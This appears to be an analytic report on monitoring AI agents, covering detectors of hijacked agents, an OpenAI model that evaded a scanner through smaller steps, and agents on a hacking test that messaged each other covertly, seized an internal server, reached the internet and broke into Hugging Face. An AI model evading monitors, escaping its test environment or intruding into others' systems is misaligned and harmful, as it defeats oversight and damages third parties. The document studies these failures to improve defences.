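| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 11 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 17 | 7 |

Regular advice helped, but it also broke more runs that were going well. In one run, the agent reached the faulty code at step 10, but the adviser wrongly concluded that it had not and told it to keep looking. The adviser suggested a repair at step 15, but by then the agent had decided to give up. LivePlan's rules take milliseconds to run, and its adviser cost between one and six cents per task. The strongest of the three models benefited least, and newer models may benefit even less.

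Without a monitor, 86 per cent of trajectories on SWE-bench Pro showed at least one of these problems. A rule that applies to so many runs can be used to trigger advice, but it would not be sensible to shut the agent down each time it applies.

After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the agent proceed so that the work doesn't stall. This is reasonable for a draft repair that nobody has installed yet. If the agent were issuing refunds, the same rule would let it get a blocked refund through by repeating the request.

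### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

Attacks on agents are probably much rarer than wasted steps. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as a complaint telling it to forward customer records. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise anomalous agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

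They then ran their own tests on two public collections. AgentDrift contains 12,536 artificial trajectories that use 103 tools, and AgentDojo contains recorded runs of commercial models. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the share of alerts that would be correct if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked.

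| Detector | AUROC, familiar tools | AUROC, no familiar tools | AUROC on AgentDojo | Correct alerts on AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only, such as the number of steps | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.482 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.473 | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.513 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, using Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 0.765 | 0.930 | 7.3% |

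The second detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but in 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks it would raise about 203 alerts, of which only about 15 would be correct. The share of correct alerts would be 11.7 per cent if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 per cent if all of them were designed to resemble attacks. TrajAD has the same problem. If its published precision and recall describe the anomalous trajectories, it flags about 17 per cent of normal ones, so with anomalies in 2 per cent of sessions only about one alert in 11 would be correct.

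To imitate unfamiliar tools, the researchers hid the tools' names during the test. The neural network went from the best detector in the table to the worst, and the rankings began to change when roughly half of the calls used unfamiliar tools. With the threshold unchanged, the network's false alarms rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent of harmless sessions. It had an input for "unknown tool", but the training data had never included it. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the tool names with that input during training, false alarms stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794. A company that gives its agents a new tool should therefore retest the monitor.

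The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo. One that read the full text of every step scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo, because it had learned phrases peculiar to the way AgentDrift was made. The only approach that transferred was AlignmentCheck, a released prompt for checking with a language model whether each action serves the user's request. Even so, most of its alarms would be false at a 2 per cent attack rate. With Llama, 9.6 per cent of its alarms on AgentDojo would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32 per cent would be correct on AgentDojo, but only 5.4 per cent on AgentDrift.

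All of these tests scored finished sessions, so a hijack counted as detected may already have done harm. The results don't show how well the same detectors would work as a check before each call, with only part of the trajectory available.

### Judging the whole trajectory

OpenAI's July post on long-running models explains why checking single actions is not enough. In one case, a scanner blocked an action that an internal model took to try to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task. The model then reached the same end through smaller steps that the scanner did not recognise. The model wrote in its comments that it was working around the scanner, so a monitor that read the whole trajectory would have had plenty of evidence.

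OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added such a monitor. The monitor reviews the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions.

To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. One missed action was a command that timed out but would otherwise have ended every process the model had permission to end. The post supports the idea of trajectory monitoring, but it doesn't show how well this monitor works because it gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or delay. OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and says it has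 since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The post appeared on 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking skill, and were looking for the answers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three overlapping episodes.

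| Episode | Onset | Detection | Attribution and decision | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave one another messages on an internal software server | 12 May | About 26 May, by an internal team | Leaders of incident response still unaware in early July | Server taken offline on 5 July; messages resumed on its replacement on 8 July |
| Agents gain control of that server | 26 June | 27 June, by a monitoring tool | Responders trace the activity to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 5 July, after the server failed |
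| Agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face | 8 July (internet), 11 July (Hugging Face) | 19 July | 20 July | 20 to 29 July |

In the second episode, detection took about a day and containment took another eight. The monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source, but the on-call staff let the test continue, so faster detection would hardly have helped. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

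In the third episode, detection was the slow step. The intrusion ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. The agents had gained administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of its servers. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour.

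Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware). On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own network, and at first nobody connected it with the breach at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the link emerged when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

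Containing the agents at the source took longer than stopping a program would. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, which would have remained compromised even after the agents' sessions ended.

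The organisational causes are fairly clear. The people who noticed the messages in May were not in charge of incidents. OpenAI had mainly monitored its models' reasoning during internal coding, while these agents were running in research tests with the usual product safeguards switched off. OpenAI also lacked a company-wide tool for quickly stopping one kind of test. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

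Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alert of 27 June, the decision to let the test continue and all of the containment.

Task difficulty was a useful warning sign. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join in. An agent that is stuck for a long time may therefore deserve closer monitoring even if it has broken no rule. LivePlan already measures this, though only to make software repairs more efficient.

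### The price of an interruption

Whether to interrupt an agent depends on how often the alarm is right. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged session is harmful, $H$ the harm that an interruption would still prevent, and $B$ the cost of interrupting a legitimate session. Interrupting is worthwhile if

$$pH > (1-p)B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{H}{B} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A detector whose alerts are correct 7.6 per cent of the time raises about 12 false alarms for each correct alert. If each false alarm takes someone five minutes to check, interrupting is worthwhile when a correct alert saves more than about an hour of work. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face causes far more work than that, so a pause can be justified even when the detector is poor. But the detector would raise 203 alerts in every 1,000 sessions, and checking them would take 17 hours.

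Delay reduces $H$, because an interruption cannot prevent harm that has already happened. By 19 July, even an accurate alert could not have prevented any of the harm at Hugging Face.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. Staff who receive an urgent alert are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. It says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An alert was also not enough in June, and the duty to pause when in doubt addresses that failure.

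A group of agents can still do a lot in an hour. At the average rate in Hugging Face's reconstruction, they would take about 160 more actions, and the company's 100 refund agents would take 72,000. On 11 July, working credentials appeared among the agents' messages only 26 minutes after settings first leaked from a Hugging Face server.

It seems better for the monitor to hold irreversible actions and access to new systems as soon as it raises an alarm, and to let the agent continue with reversible work while someone investigates. A false alarm would delay a few refunds by half an hour. If the alarm was correct, the company could undo most of the agent's changes. OpenAI's coding product already has a review of this kind, in which a second model examines tool calls that need special permission before they run. Preliminary experiments on recorded sessions from the incident suggest that this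 review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but the tests that led to the intrusion ran without it.
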